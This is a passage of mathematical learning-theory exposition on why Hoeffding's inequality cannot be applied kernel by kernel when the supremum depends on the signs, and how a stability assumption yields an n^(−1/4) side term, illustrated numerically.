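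The same step also applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits a sum of random signs with fixed coefficients, to one kernel at a time. But the class contains infinitely many kernels, and the supremum is taken over them after the signs are drawn, so the kernel can depend on the signs. This difficulty led to the terms Δᵢⱼ in 2023. Stability helps by limiting each Δᵢⱼ to order 1/√n for typical samples and a fixed training time. The n² terms then add about n^(3/2) under the square root, which suggests a side term of order n^(−1/4). With constants set to 1, this side term is 0.13 for 4,000 examples, and halving it would take 16 times as much data.
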